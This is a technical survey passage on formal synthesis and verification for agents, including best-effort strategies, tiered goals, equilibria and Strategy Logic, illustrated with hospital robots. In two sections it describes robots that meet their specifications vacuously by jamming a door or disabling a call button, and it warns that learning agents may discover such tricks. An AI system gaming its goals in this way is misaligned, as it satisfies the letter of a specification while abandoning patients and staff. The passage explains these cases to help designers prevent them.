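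HypRL also needs a central controller that observes everything. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement at run time. The agents train together, but afterwards each acts on its own partial observations. The paper reports clear advantages over standard methods in simulated battles from the game StarCraft II and in a wildfire benchmark.

A small example of theirs shows both the appeal and the risk of "there is". A firefighting drone and a medical drone each have two possible histories, and they must stay less than 3 cells apart until the firefighter reaches a certain corner. Three of the four combinations work. In the fourth, the drones end up in opposite corners, four moves apart. The ∀∀ version of the goal therefore scores 0.75, while the ∀∃ version scores 1 because one of the medical drone's histories works with both of the firefighter's. But if the medical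 drone can't tell which history it needs and picks one at random, as the firefighter does, the two lose contact in a quarter of runs.

*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) works with signal temporal logic instead and computes a controller without learning. The algorithm proposes a controller, searches for a run that breaks the formula, adds that run to the cases the next controller must handle, and repeats. If the set of possible control inputs is infinite, the algorithm needs a limit on the number of rounds.

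### What would have happened that day

The robots in the wildfire and map tests work side by side, so both traces occur. For the nurses, one of the two runs never takes place, and neither HyperLTL formula identifies the run that would have happened on the same day with the same chance events. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) presents a logic with an operator that expresses how likely a formula would have been to hold, given an observed run, if the agent had followed a different strategy.

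The counterfactual method translates the MDP into a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as the result of the state, the action and a separate source of chance. It uses the observed run as evidence of how chance turned out, then replays the day with the same luck and a different strategy. On a day with quiet lifts, the 45-minute round would have taken 30 minutes under the different strategy, so the robot delayed the nurse by 15 minutes. On a busy day, it would have taken 50 minutes, so the robot saved 5.

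The answer depends on more than the MDP's probabilities. Suppose the nurse finds a free lift on half of all days, with or without the robot. The lift could be free on the same days either way, in which case the robot never makes a difference. Or it could be free with the robot on exactly the days when it would have been busy without it, so the robot delays the nurse on half of all days and helps on the rest. Both cases have the same transition probabilities. The hospital can't tell them apart from records of real days, because each day happens either with the robot or without it, so it has to make an assumption about how the lifts work.

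Judging the goal also requires defining what it means for the robot to be "absent." If the nurses would then have to fetch the medicine themselves, their rounds would take much longer, so the robot could block a corridor for ten minutes and still meet the goal. If a porter would bring the medicine instead, the same ten minutes would probably count as a delay.

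## Judging an agent when success cannot be guaranteed

A hospital may know what its nurses can do but not how often they do it. Nobody can then calculate a satisfaction probability, so the hospital has to judge the courier robot by how its strategy fares against the different things a nurse might do.

Suppose two doors lead to the ward. The robot has to choose where to wait before a nurse opens one of them, and the door stays open so briefly that only a robot already standing there gets through. The robot could wait at either door, or between them, too far from both to get through. The goal is `F delivered`, and a robot that gets through can always deliver the packet.

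### Four success criteria

Most research on this problem treats the environment as a player in a game. An environment strategy maps what the agent has done so far to the environment's next move, and one strategy for each player determines a single trace. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin) defines three of the criteria below in these terms. *Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) introduces the remaining one, "good-enough".

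- A strategy is winning if it satisfies the formula against every environment strategy.
- It wins under an assumption if it satisfies the formula against every environment strategy that guarantees the assumption.
- It is good-enough if it satisfies the formula on every sequence of environment moves for which some sequence of agent moves would have satisfied it.
- It is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environment strategies and at least one more. A strategy that did so would strictly dominate it.

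| Criterion | Go left | Go right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | no | no | no |
| Winning, assuming the nurse opens the left door | yes | no | no |
| Good-enough | no | no | no |
| Best-effort | yes | yes | no |
| Best-effort, assuming the nurse opens the left door | yes | no | no |

Going left succeeds against a nurse who always opens the left door and fails against one who always opens the right. Going right has the opposite results, so neither strategy dominates the other. Waiting never succeeds, so both dominate it.

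No strategy is good-enough. The robot could have been standing at whichever door the nurse opens, so a good-enough strategy would have to succeed in both cases. Almagor and Kupferman give `G (X p ↔ q)` as an example with the same structure. The environment controls p, and the system has to make q true exactly when p will be true at the next step. A correct output exists for every input, but the system would have to know the next value of p in advance to produce it.

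The assumption about the nurse settles the choice because it rules out every nurse against whom going right would succeed. Evidence that only makes such a nurse unlikely doesn't settle it. If the nurse opened the left door on 99 of the last 100 days, going right is still best-effort, since a nurse who opens the right door remains possible. The hospital must therefore be willing to rely completely on any assumption it adopts. It may be considering several assumptions, and *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends best-effort strategies to sets of assumptions that may contradict one another.

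### When the robot could have succeeded

The good-enough criterion is more useful when the environment can make success impossible. Almagor and Kupferman consider a system that receives requests and issues grants, with the goal

`G F (req ∧ grant) ∧ G F (¬req ∧ ¬grant)`

The system must do two things infinitely often: grant during a request, and withhold a grant when there is no request. It has no winning strategy, because the requests may stop. But a system that grants exactly when there is a request is good-enough, since it fails only if the requests eventually stop forever or never pause again, and then no system could succeed.

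Another of their examples can be applied to the two doors if the nurse opens one of them every day. Suppose the robot has to guess "left" and "right" correctly infinitely often each. It cannot guarantee this, just as it cannot guarantee guessing correctly every day, but it can always pick the door that the nurse did not open the day before. If the nurse opens both doors infinitely often, the nurse must keep switching, and the robot is right at every switch. If the nurse eventually sticks to one door, nobody could have met the goal.

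Without assumptions, every winning strategy is good-enough and every good-enough strategy is best-effort. The converses fail, and best-effort can be much weaker than good-enough. For example, a system might answer correctly at even steps but do the opposite at odd steps, granting only when there is no request. If all the requests come at odd steps, it never grants one, although success was possible, so it isn't good-enough. It is still best-effort because no other strategy dominates it. The definition also covers an environment that stops making requests forever as soon as the system answers correctly at an odd step, and there this system can succeed while one that always answers correctly can't.

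The good-enough criterion has a different weakness. It treats the environment's moves as fixed in advance. Suppose a nurse always opens the door the robot doesn't choose. The robot goes left, and the nurse opens the right door. Under the good-enough criterion, the robot has missed a chance, since going right would have matched the nurse's move. But if the robot had gone right, the nurse would have opened the left door. The criterion therefore suits weather and timetables better than people who react to the robot. The best-effort criterion compares two strategies against the same nurse, including how the nurse reacts to each.

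A good-enough system also doesn't tell its users whether it has succeeded. Almagor and Kupferman suggest adding monitors that raise flags during the run:

- Green means that the system can now guarantee success.
- Blue means that the formula will be true whatever happens next.
- Red means that no continuation can satisfy the formula.

For the courier, the green flag goes up when the nurse opens the robot's door, the blue flag when the packet is in the drawer, and the red flag when the nurse opens the other door. Once a flag goes up, it stays up. Almagor and Kupferman prove that a good-enough system always raises the green flag if the inputs so far made that possible. But some runs succeed without any flag going up. For example, if the goal is that the corridor is always quiet, there could still be noise after each quiet minute.

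They also let the designer split the specification into a strong part, which the system must satisfy in every environment, and a weak part, which it must satisfy whenever possible. For the courier, the strong part could be "always stop when the emergency button is pressed" and the weak part could be "deliver the packet".

The idea extends to degrees of satisfaction. If the best score the environment allows is 0.8 on one day and 0.3 on another, a good-enough system has to reach 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. In one of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean only the rooms whose doors are open. Its designer can judge it by the ratio of rooms cleaned to rooms open, the difference between them, or some other function of the two numbers. The ratio has the same problem as the courier's share of the best possible clearance, because a robot that cleans every open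 room gets full marks even when almost every door is shut.

When success is scored by degree, lowering the pass mark can make the task harder. Suppose the nurse may also open both doors, and the robot scores 1 for getting through when both are open and 0.5 when only one is. If the pass mark is 1, only the case with both doors open counts, and the robot can choose either door. Lowering the pass mark to 0.5 makes the cases with one open door count too, and then no strategy is good-enough.

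### Checking a strategy history by history

Aminof and colleagues judge a strategy by looking at histories, which are the finite beginnings of runs. Their test is equivalent to comparing the strategy with every possible rival against every possible environment, which would take forever. From each history, the agent can guarantee success, can succeed only if the environment cooperates, or cannot succeed at all. A strategy is best-effort if it guarantees success wherever some strategy could, and otherwise keeps success possible wherever it can be.

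| History | Success | What a best-effort robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has not moved yet | still possible | go to either door |
| It went left and the nurse opened the left door | guaranteed | go through and deliver the packet |
| It went left and the nurse opened the right door | lost | anything it likes |
| It waited | lost | anything it likes |

A robot that goes left and then ignores the open door is therefore not best-effort. Neither is one that waits, because waiting rules out a success that was still possible.

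De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, use the test to prove that a best-effort strategy always exists. They start with any strategy and look for a history from which it does worse than it could. From that history onwards, they replace it with one that does as well as possible, then move on to the next such history. The repaired strategies approach a limit that passes the test everywhere.

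To compute such a strategy, their algorithm solves two games on the same model. In the first, the environment is an opponent, and the solution covers every situation from which the agent can force success. In the second, the environment is a partner, and the solution covers every situation from which success is possible. The agent follows the first solution where it can force success and the second where success is possible but can't be forced. Where success is impossible, it may take any legal action.

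In one example, a robot builds an arch out of blocks next to a person who can also move the blocks. The robot has no winning strategy, because the person can always take the arch apart. An ordinary synthesis tool would report this and return no strategy. A best-effort robot keeps working towards the arch and finishes it if the person helps or makes a mistake.

A best-effort strategy is guaranteed to exist, but the criterion requires very little of an agent when its goal cannot be achieved. If the goal is impossible from the start, every strategy is best-effort. Once a robot with the goal `F delivered ∧ G ¬close` has come too close to one visitor, the criterion gives it no more guidance than the formula does.

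### How hard the criteria are to compute

Aminof and colleagues prove that finding a best-effort strategy for an LTL or LTLf goal, with or without an assumption, is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as finding a winning strategy. A more obvious way of stating the problem, in a logic about strategies, had given an upper bound with four exponentials instead of two. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an engineer can ask for best effort from the start and still get a winning strategy whenever there is one.

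Almagor and Kupferman prove that good-enough synthesis for LTL is also 2EXPTIME-complete. Much of the difficulty comes from turning the formula into an automaton. In *The 2-Token Theorem*, Lehtinen and Prakash (2025) show that the problem is easier when the specification is already a deterministic parity automaton, which labels its transitions with numbered priorities. For any fixed number of priorities, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a good-enough strategy exists. If the number can vary, the problem is in PSPACE.

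It also helps to treat the goal and the building separately, since the goal is usually short and the description of the building long. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the time needed to compute a best-effort strategy grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal, but only singly exponentially with the length of the building's description. If the goal is simply to reach some situation, the time is polynomial in the length of the goal.

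In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) compared three implementations that represent the automata compactly as Boolean formulas. The fastest used one shared model for all its games, even though this left fewer chances to shrink the automata. It was also faster than leading tools that look only for winning strategies.

### Keeping as many goals as possible

A hospital usually has several goals for its robot, and the robot may be able to achieve each one separately but not all of them together. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) look for strategies that satisfy as many goals as possible, and show that this can be defined in more than one way.

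In their example, a robot has five equally valuable goals, one for visiting each of Rooms 1 to 5. One path leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch that the environment controls, which determines whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. From Room 2, the robot can also go down to Rooms 4 and 5 instead of on to Room 3.

| Method | What it maximizes | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
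| Max-guarantee | The goals it can promise by name before it starts | Room 1 |
| Max-observation | The number of goals it achieves in its worst run | The switch, for two rooms |
| Incremental max-observation | The same number, worked out again after every history | The switch, and from Room 2 on to Rooms 4 and 5, for three rooms |

Before the robot sets off, it can't guarantee reaching any particular room beyond the switch, so max-guarantee gives that path no credit. Max-observation only counts rooms at the end of each run, and every run through the switch includes at least two. It ranks the two routes onward from Room 2 equally, because the other switch position limits the worst case to two rooms whichever route the robot takes. The incremental method ranks the route through Rooms 4 and 5 higher, because by Room 2 the robot knows the switch is in the favorable position.

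Goals can have different values. If G(φ) is the value of promising φ and V(φ) the value of achieving it, then

- max-guarantee maximizes the sum of G(φ) over all the goals that the strategy satisfies in every run;
- max-observation maximizes the smallest sum of V(φ), in any run, over the goals satisfied in that run.

Whether a promised delivery to one ward is better than unpredictable deliveries to two depends on how other people use the information. If a ward that can't expect the robot will send a porter to the pharmacy in the morning, the promise may be worth more. If all the wards just wait, two deliveries are better than one.

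Cao and colleagues tested four algorithms, two of them for the incremental method, on 1,145 cases from a synthesis competition. Each case had a specification of 2 to 50 formulas that no strategy could guarantee together. The tests ran on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per case. Max-guarantee solved 1,060 cases, and the other three solved between 1,005 and 1,008. In thirty cases, the program ran out of time while translating the formulas into automata.

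Max-guarantee was often faster because it can leave out the automata for goals it has dropped. Max-observation has to track every combination of goals that would meet the target. If the target is 16 goals out of 20, there are 4,845 combinations. The incremental methods took about as long as basic max-observation, and sometimes less.

Max-observation ensured a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases. Most of the competition's specifications evidently contain nothing like the switch, which is unsurprising because each was written as a single task. The tests show that the methods are computationally practical, but they give little evidence of how often the choice of method would matter in a hospital.

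Counting goals also raises a problem that doesn't appear in the five-room example. Suppose the courier's goals are a delivery to ward A, a delivery to ward B and `G ¬close`, and the only route to both wards leads through a crowd. If the goals have equal values, the robot goes through the crowd, because two deliveries count for more than keeping its distance from people. If the hospital sets the value of `G ¬close` to 1 and of each delivery to 0.4, the robot keeps its distance, because the deliveries total only 0.8. A third delivery would raise that total to 1.2 and send the robot through the crowd again. Splitting one delivery into "arrive" and "hand over" can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues' method lets the hospital name goals that the robot must guarantee before it counts the rest, which avoids the problem as long as the robot can guarantee them.

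### Goals in tiers

The hospital can also rank its goals. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) divides a goal into tiers, each of which requires everything in the tier below it and usually something more. Its example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. The robot starts in Office A and can move freely among Offices A to D, but the building manager may shut the gates to Labs I and II at any time.

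| Tier | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clean Office D |
| 2 | Clean Office D and Lab II |
| 3 | Clean Lab II and then Office D |

At the start the gates are open and the robot could reach Lab II. But the manager might lock it in, and then it would never clean Office D. The robot can guarantee tier 1 only by staying away from the labs until Office D is clean, which rules out tier 3 but leaves tier 2 possible. The robot therefore goes through the offices to Office D and cleans it. If the gates are open then, it can guarantee tier 2, so it cleans Lab II.

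De Giacomo and colleagues call this an adaptive strategy. After every history, it guarantees the highest tier it can and, without giving up that guarantee, keeps the highest possible further tier within reach. A best-effort strategy for one tier alone might not do both. The robot could clean Office D and stop if its only goal were tier 1, or start with Lab II and get locked in if its only goal were tier 2.

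Adaptive strategies always exist, and the computation required grows only with the square of the number of tiers. Max-guarantee may require trying every subset of the goals, and 20 goals have over a million subsets. Tiers avoid this search because it is enough to determine how far up the list the robot can get.

A ranking also protects safety better than a count does, because no number of deliveries can outweigh a lower tier that the robot can guarantee. This protection disappears if the robot can't guarantee even tier 1. Suppose tier 1 is `G ¬close`, tier 2 adds a delivery, and a visitor could walk up to the robot anywhere in the building, including at its dock. The robot can't guarantee either tier, so the definition requires it to avoid ruling out the highest tier that is still possible. If it can do that only by going through a crowded lobby, it has to enter the lobby, even though staying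 at the dock would be much safer.

### Making the assumption false

So far, a robot that met a criterion had also done something useful or at least tried to. That isn't always so. Suppose the hospital wants to say "if called doors open, then deliver" and writes

`G (ring → F open) → F delivered`

where `ring` means that the robot has rung at the ward door. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false. The robot can ring once and jam the door with its bumper. The door never opens, the assumption fails, and the robot has satisfied the formula without delivering anything.

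Aminof and colleagues avoid this by using the assumption to restrict which environments count, rather than making it part of the goal. An assumption is admissible only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the agent does. If the robot can jam the door, the hospital's assumption doesn't meet that condition, so the hospital has to weaken it, for example to `G ((ring ∧ G ¬jammed) → F open)`. Jamming the door then leaves the assumption true, and the robot still has to deliver the packet.

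The two ways of using an assumption are interchangeable for winning strategies, provided the assumption is admissible, but not for best-effort strategies. Aminof and colleagues show this with an example about the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, which has to load boxes onto a cargo ship and can lift at most 30 kilograms per step. Under the spaceport's rules, it faces dismantling if it stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if boxes remain when the ship has to leave. If it sees Luke Skywalker, it is rescued two steps later. Its goal is `¬dismantled U rescued`.

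A best-effort droid that takes the rules as its assumption keeps loading and hopes to see Luke. But suppose its goal is "if the spaceport follows the rules, then `¬dismantled U rescued`". Consider a spaceport that starts with 40 kilograms of boxes and behaves as follows:

- If the droid loads nothing, the spaceport leaves it alone. This breaks the rules, so the "if … then" goal is true.
- If the droid starts loading, the ship has to leave at once and the spaceport dismantles the droid. This follows the rules, so the goal is false.

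Because of this one spaceport, no strategy that starts by loading can dominate one that starts by doing nothing. So some best-effort strategy for the "if … then" goal starts by doing nothing, even though every spaceport that follows the rules would then dismantle the droid.

Finite traces give the robot another way to succeed without achieving anything, because it decides when the run ends. On infinite traces, good-enough synthesis amounts to finding a winning strategy for "if some behaviour would have met the goal on these inputs, then the goal is met". Li et al. (2021), in *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, prove that this doesn't work for LTLf. In the two-door example, the robot can end the run while both doors are still shut. No behaviour could have delivered the packet in such a short run, so the "if" part is false and the robot wins. Their algorithm for finite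 traces avoids this problem, and in their tests it was orders of magnitude faster than translating the goal into LTL.

Some synthesis methods let the designer use an assumption that the agent could break, but reject any strategy that makes the assumption impossible to satisfy. After every history that the strategy allows, at least one continuation must satisfy the assumption. This rules out jamming the door permanently, but the agent may lean on it so heavily that it opens only if three nurses push together, because the assumption could still be satisfied.

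De Giacomo and colleagues use a simpler safeguard in their model of the arch-building task. They require the environment to have at least one legal reaction to every legal action, so the robot can't win by leaving the person without a legal move. But this rule covers only single moves, so it can't express a guarantee such as "called doors open eventually".

All these safeguards apply to the hospital's model. If the engineers left out the possibility of a jammed door, the model makes it appear that the door can always satisfy the original assumption, so every method accepts that assumption. A robot that learns by trial and error in the real building may still discover that its bumper can jam the door.

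### Removing the reason to act

The response goal `G (call → F respond)` contains no assumption about the environment, but the robot can satisfy it vacuously too, by disabling the call button. `call` is then never true, so the formula holds throughout the shift even if the robot never responds.

In ordinary synthesis this strategy can't arise, because the environment controls `call` and can make it true at any moment. It becomes possible once the robot's actions affect which calls get through, as they do in a Markov decision process that includes the button.

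Engineers can use a vacuity check to find empty successes. They replace part of a formula with something harder to satisfy and see whether the system still passes. If it does, the replaced part did not affect the result. Replacing `F respond` with `false` turns the response goal into `G (call → false)`, which means the same as `G ¬call`. If every run of the robot satisfies this formula, no call ever occurred, so the robot's success was empty.

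When the hospital applies the check to the log of a single night, the result is the same whether the button was broken or all the patients were asleep. The check also misses a robot that answers one call and then disables the button. `G ¬call` is false in that case, so the success counts as genuine, although the robot ignored everyone who pressed the button later.

A separate predicate, `pressed`, for the button press would help with both. Under `G (pressed → F respond)`, the robot must still respond when the button is dead, as long as something other than the button's own wiring detects the press. But the robot could still remove the button so that nobody can press it.

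To prevent that, the hospital can require that patients always remain able to call. Like the robot's ability to return to the pharmacy, this goal is about what could happen, so it needs branching time and is written `AG EF pressed`. It rules out removing the button at any point in the shift, even on a night when nobody wants to call. It still allows moving the button to the far side of the room, because a patient could get up and press it.

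## Goals among other agents with goals of their own

The two-door example gave the nurse no goal, so a best-effort robot has to allow for everything the nurse might do, including always opening the wrong door. A real nurse usually wants the medicine to arrive. If the hospital also writes the nurse's goal as a formula, it can ask what the robot and nurse can achieve together and what each is likely to do when their goals conflict.

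### What a group can bring about

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) prefixes a temporal formula with a group of agents. `⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ` means that the members of group C have strategies that together make φ true, whatever the other agents do.

Suppose that once per shift the robot and the nurse each pick one of two doors at the same moment, and the robot gets through only if they pick the same door.

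- `⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F delivered` is false, because the nurse may pick the other door.
- `⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ G ¬delivered` is also false, because the nurse can't be sure of avoiding the robot's door.
- `⟨⟨robot, nurse⟩⟩ F delivered` is true, because they can both pick the left door.

The third formula means only that a successful joint plan exists. The nurse may not know the plan or want to follow it.

A group may also be able to meet either of two requirements but not both at once. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, gives the example of two warehouse robots carrying large pallets from a left or a right loading bay. They have to pick the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle and delay them. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line at that bay, and each delay takes 1 point from both lines.

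If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, each delivery takes three steps. Robots that always serve the left bay earn the left line (4 − 1)/3 = 1 point per step, and always serving the right bay would earn the right line the same amount. If they alternate, each line gets (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3 of a point per step, and no strategy can guarantee both lines more. The robots also need to remember which bay they served last, because the traffic can stop a strategy without memory from continuing to serve both bays.

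Najib's logic therefore attaches the required averages to the group operator, so a single joint strategy must achieve both the averages and the temporal goal. For one average, checking such a formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*, the version of ATL that allows any LTL formula after the group.

### Strategies with names

Strategy Logic goes further by giving strategies names. `⟨⟨x⟩⟩` means "there is a strategy x such that", `[[x]]` means "for every strategy x", and `(robot, x)` means that the robot follows x. The order of these operators matters:

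- `⟨⟨x⟩⟩ [[y]] (robot, x)(nurse, y) F delivered`
- `[[y]] ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ (robot, x)(nurse, y) F delivered`

The first formula is false in the door example because no single choice works against every nurse. The second is true because x may depend on y, so one door can work for a nurse who picks left and another for a nurse who picks right. This is little help to a robot that doesn't know the nurse's plan. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, distinguish knowing that a successful strategy exists from knowing which strategy it is. Their extension of the logic can express both, and can also require an agent to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

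Named strategies also make it possible to define a Nash equilibrium. This is a choice of one strategy for each agent such that no agent could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. As Knight and Maubert note, ATL can't express this. It has no way to hold the nurse's strategy fixed while trying out alternatives for the robot. In Strategy Logic, with φ as the robot's goal and ψ as the nurse's, the formula is

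`⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ (robot, x)(nurse, y) [((⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (robot, z) φ) → φ) ∧ ((⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (nurse, z) ψ) → ψ)]`

This means that there are strategies x for the robot and y for the nurse such that if the robot could achieve its goal by switching to some strategy z, it already achieves it with x, and the same is true of the nurse with y.

### Safe against rational drivers

Rational verification checks whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium, or in all of them, when each agent's goal is a formula. The two checks can give different results. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, describes two people who take turns having the chance to sign a document and earn money only if both sign. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium, but so is neither ever signing, because neither can gain by signing alone. The property "both eventually sign" therefore holds in some Nash equilibrium but not in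 every one.

The second equilibrium is odd because it relies on the second person refusing to sign even after the first has signed. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. Both people sign in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The case for assuming that other agents are rational is clearest with a self-driving car. Its first priority is not to kill anyone, and its second is to reach its destination. If the car had to be safe against everything other drivers might do, even all conspiring to kill its passenger, its best strategy, as Brice points out, would be to stay in the garage. Rational verification fixes the car's strategy and considers only responses in which the other drivers pursue their own goals sensibly.

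A strategy passes if it works against every rational response, so it passes automatically when no rational response exists. Brice calls this problem the temptation of chaos. In one of the thesis's examples, a player with no choices always receives 0, but the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the definition implies that this player is guaranteed more than 1. This guarantee is vacuous, like the success of the robot that jammed the door to make its assumption false.

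Brice fixes this by considering the responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The test uses the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists, which is 1 in this example, and correctly shows that the player isn't guaranteed more than 1. Among the types of game in the thesis, the problem arises only for subgame-perfect equilibria in games where players care about their long-run average payoff.

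In the closing discussion, Brice also questions whether a system is safe if its safety property holds only against responses that form an equilibrium, since neither theory nor experiments guarantee that people will choose one. This objection seems serious for the car, because a drunk driver isn't following an equilibrium strategy, and even sensible drivers may each expect a different equilibrium. The assumption that agents play an equilibrium is easier to defend when a designer controls all of them and can give them one as a protocol. For this, Brice suggests strong secure equilibria, in which no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members.

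In some games, there is also no algorithm that can check equilibria in every case. Rational verification for Nash equilibria is undecidable in energy games, where each player has to keep a running total, such as a battery charge, from falling below zero. It is coNP-complete in parity games, a standard form for LTL goals after translation into automata.

### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two courier robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. At the same moment, each has to choose whether to go ahead or to yield by backing into an alcove. Each robot's score is the degree to which its goal of prompt delivery is satisfied. In each cell, robot A's score comes first.

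| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.6 |
| A yields | 0.6, 1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If both go, they block each other and neither delivers. If both yield, they lose a lot of time but eventually deliver.

There are two equilibria without random choices. Either A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. The robot that goes would drop from 1 to 0.3 by yielding, and the robot that yields would drop from 0.6 to 0 by going.

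In another equilibrium, both robots choose at random. If B goes with probability q, A can expect 1 − q from going and 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) from yielding. These are equal when q is 7/13, or about 54 per cent. If both robots go with this probability, each scores about 0.46 on average, and they block each other 29 per cent of the time. Both would do better if one of them always yielded. If they met every day and took turns, they would average 0.8 each.

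With true-or-false goals, a robot's delivery either passes or fails, and the equilibria depend on the pass mark.

| Score needed to pass | One goes, one yields | Both yield | Both go | Equilibria without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | both pass | both pass | both fail | one robot yields, or both do |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.6 | both pass | both fail | both fail | one robot yields |
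| Above 0.6 | only the robot that goes passes | both fail | both fail | one robot yields, or neither does |

The plain formula `F delivered` has no deadline, so it corresponds to the first row. Robot A could yield every day for a year, and both robots would still have perfect records. Both yielding is also an equilibrium under this formula, because two robots that deliver late have no reason to change. With a strict pass mark, even blocking the corridor is an equilibrium, because each robot fails whether it goes or yields and so gains nothing by getting out of the way.

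### Strategy Logic with degrees

SL[F], introduced by Bouyer and colleagues, combines Strategy Logic with the graded formulas of LTL[F]. In it, `⟨⟨x⟩⟩ φ` has the highest value that a choice of x can give φ, and `[[x]] φ` has the lowest. In one example, a carrier drone has to bring an object to a rescue point while a guard drone helps it keep away from a hostile drone. The value of `distance U safe` is the smallest distance between the carrier and the hostile drone before the object is safe, or 0 if the object never reaches safety. The carrier and the guard choose strategies that make this value as high as possible. If the guard secretly learns the hostile drone's plan, the guard's quantifier moves to the right of the hostile drone's, as in the second door formula.

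SL[F] can also measure how far a choice of strategies is from an equilibrium by taking the most that any one agent could gain by switching strategies. In the corridor, this distance is 0 if exactly one robot yields, 0.7 if both yield and 0.6 if both go. SL[F] cannot represent the equilibrium in which the robots choose at random, because its strategies pick a definite action after every history.

Bouyer and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always determine whether the value of an SL[F] formula in a given model lies in a given range. For formulas with at most k nested strategy quantifiers, the problem is (k + 1)-EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow like a tower of k + 1 exponentials. The formula for an equilibrium between two agents nests three quantifiers, so the general bound on its running time is a tower of four exponentials.

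One of their formulas describes a controller that has to do well in the worst equilibrium among the other agents. This formula is subject to the "temptation of chaos" because it has the best possible value, 1, if those agents have no equilibrium.

### Learning to reach an equilibrium

All these methods need a model of the environment, but Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents without one. Each agent has an LTLf formula and a minimum probability with which the formula should hold. An automaton tracks the formula during each episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true. They aim for strategies in which one chosen agent meets its minimum and no agent could raise its own probability of success by more than 0.05 by switching strategies. The other agents don't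 have to meet their minimums, but their goals still affect how they behave.

Adalat and colleagues tested five families of learning algorithms on eight games, with five training runs each. In some versions, the agents also learned from recorded episodes replayed from a different automaton state, as if the agent had already made more or less progress towards its goal. The table shows the most successful agent in each game, with the algorithm that worked best for it. The last column is the sum of the gains each agent in the game could make by switching strategies, estimated by training it further while the other agents' strategies stayed fixed.

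| Game | Agent's goal | Required | Achieved | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 2 players | Guard keeps the intruder from its target | 0.1 | 0.979 | 0 |
| Capture, 2 players | Intruder avoids capture and collisions | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Pursuit, 3 players | Intruder reaches the target without a collision | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.008 |
| Capture, 3 players | Intruder avoids capture and collisions | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.002 |
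| Coins | Collect a coin of its own colour before one of the other's | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag twice in a row, then keep matching each other | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Commons Harvest | Collect an apple and never get zapped | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.206 |
| Territory | Claim territory before the other player | 0.25 | 0.923 | 0.031 |

The results are mostly good, but several of the required probabilities were low, and the table leaves out the agents that did worse. In Commons Harvest, the agents could still gain a lot by switching strategies. The agent's success rate there was only just above the required minimum, and a test of 1,000 episodes has a margin of error of about 0.043, so the test doesn't confirm that the agent met its requirement. The estimated gains could also be too low, since further training may miss a better strategy.

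In the two-player capture game, no amount of training could have made the guard meet its requirement. The guard had to catch the intruder with a probability of at least 0.3, but the intruder has a strategy that keeps this probability to about 0.13. In any equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05, the guard's chance is therefore at most 0.18. Anyone who sets a requirement for one agent needs to know what the other agents can do to stop it from being met.

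Adalat and colleagues prove that one of the algorithms, Nash-Q, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. When there are several equilibria, their version picks the one with the highest total score and breaks ties by the highest minimum score. This doesn't settle which robot should wait in the corridor, because both equilibria without random choices have a total of 1.6 and a minimum of 0.6. The proof requires that tiny errors in the estimated scores don't make the chosen equilibrium's scores jump. In the corridor, such an error could switch A's score between 1 and 0.6, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Nash-Q finished only one of the eight games, Stag Hunt, within the 96-hour limit.

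### Agents in a business process

An organization can also write rules for a process and leave some decisions to agents. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for travel expenses. The traveller labels a trip as customer-facing or internal. For customer-facing trips, an expense handler checks the documents and can approve the claim, deny it or ask for a new version. For internal trips, a manager approves or denies the claim.

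The traveller's goal is `F approved`. The handler wants to approve claims with good documents and to deny or return the rest. The manager's only goal is to reach a decision. What the traveller should do if the documents are poor depends on who makes the decisions and what the agents assume about each other.

| Setting | Example of the traveller's strategy |
|---|---|
| One controller chooses everyone's strategy | Use the internal route, where the manager approves everything |
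| The traveller assumes that the manager denies everything and the handler returns poor claims | Use the customer-facing route |
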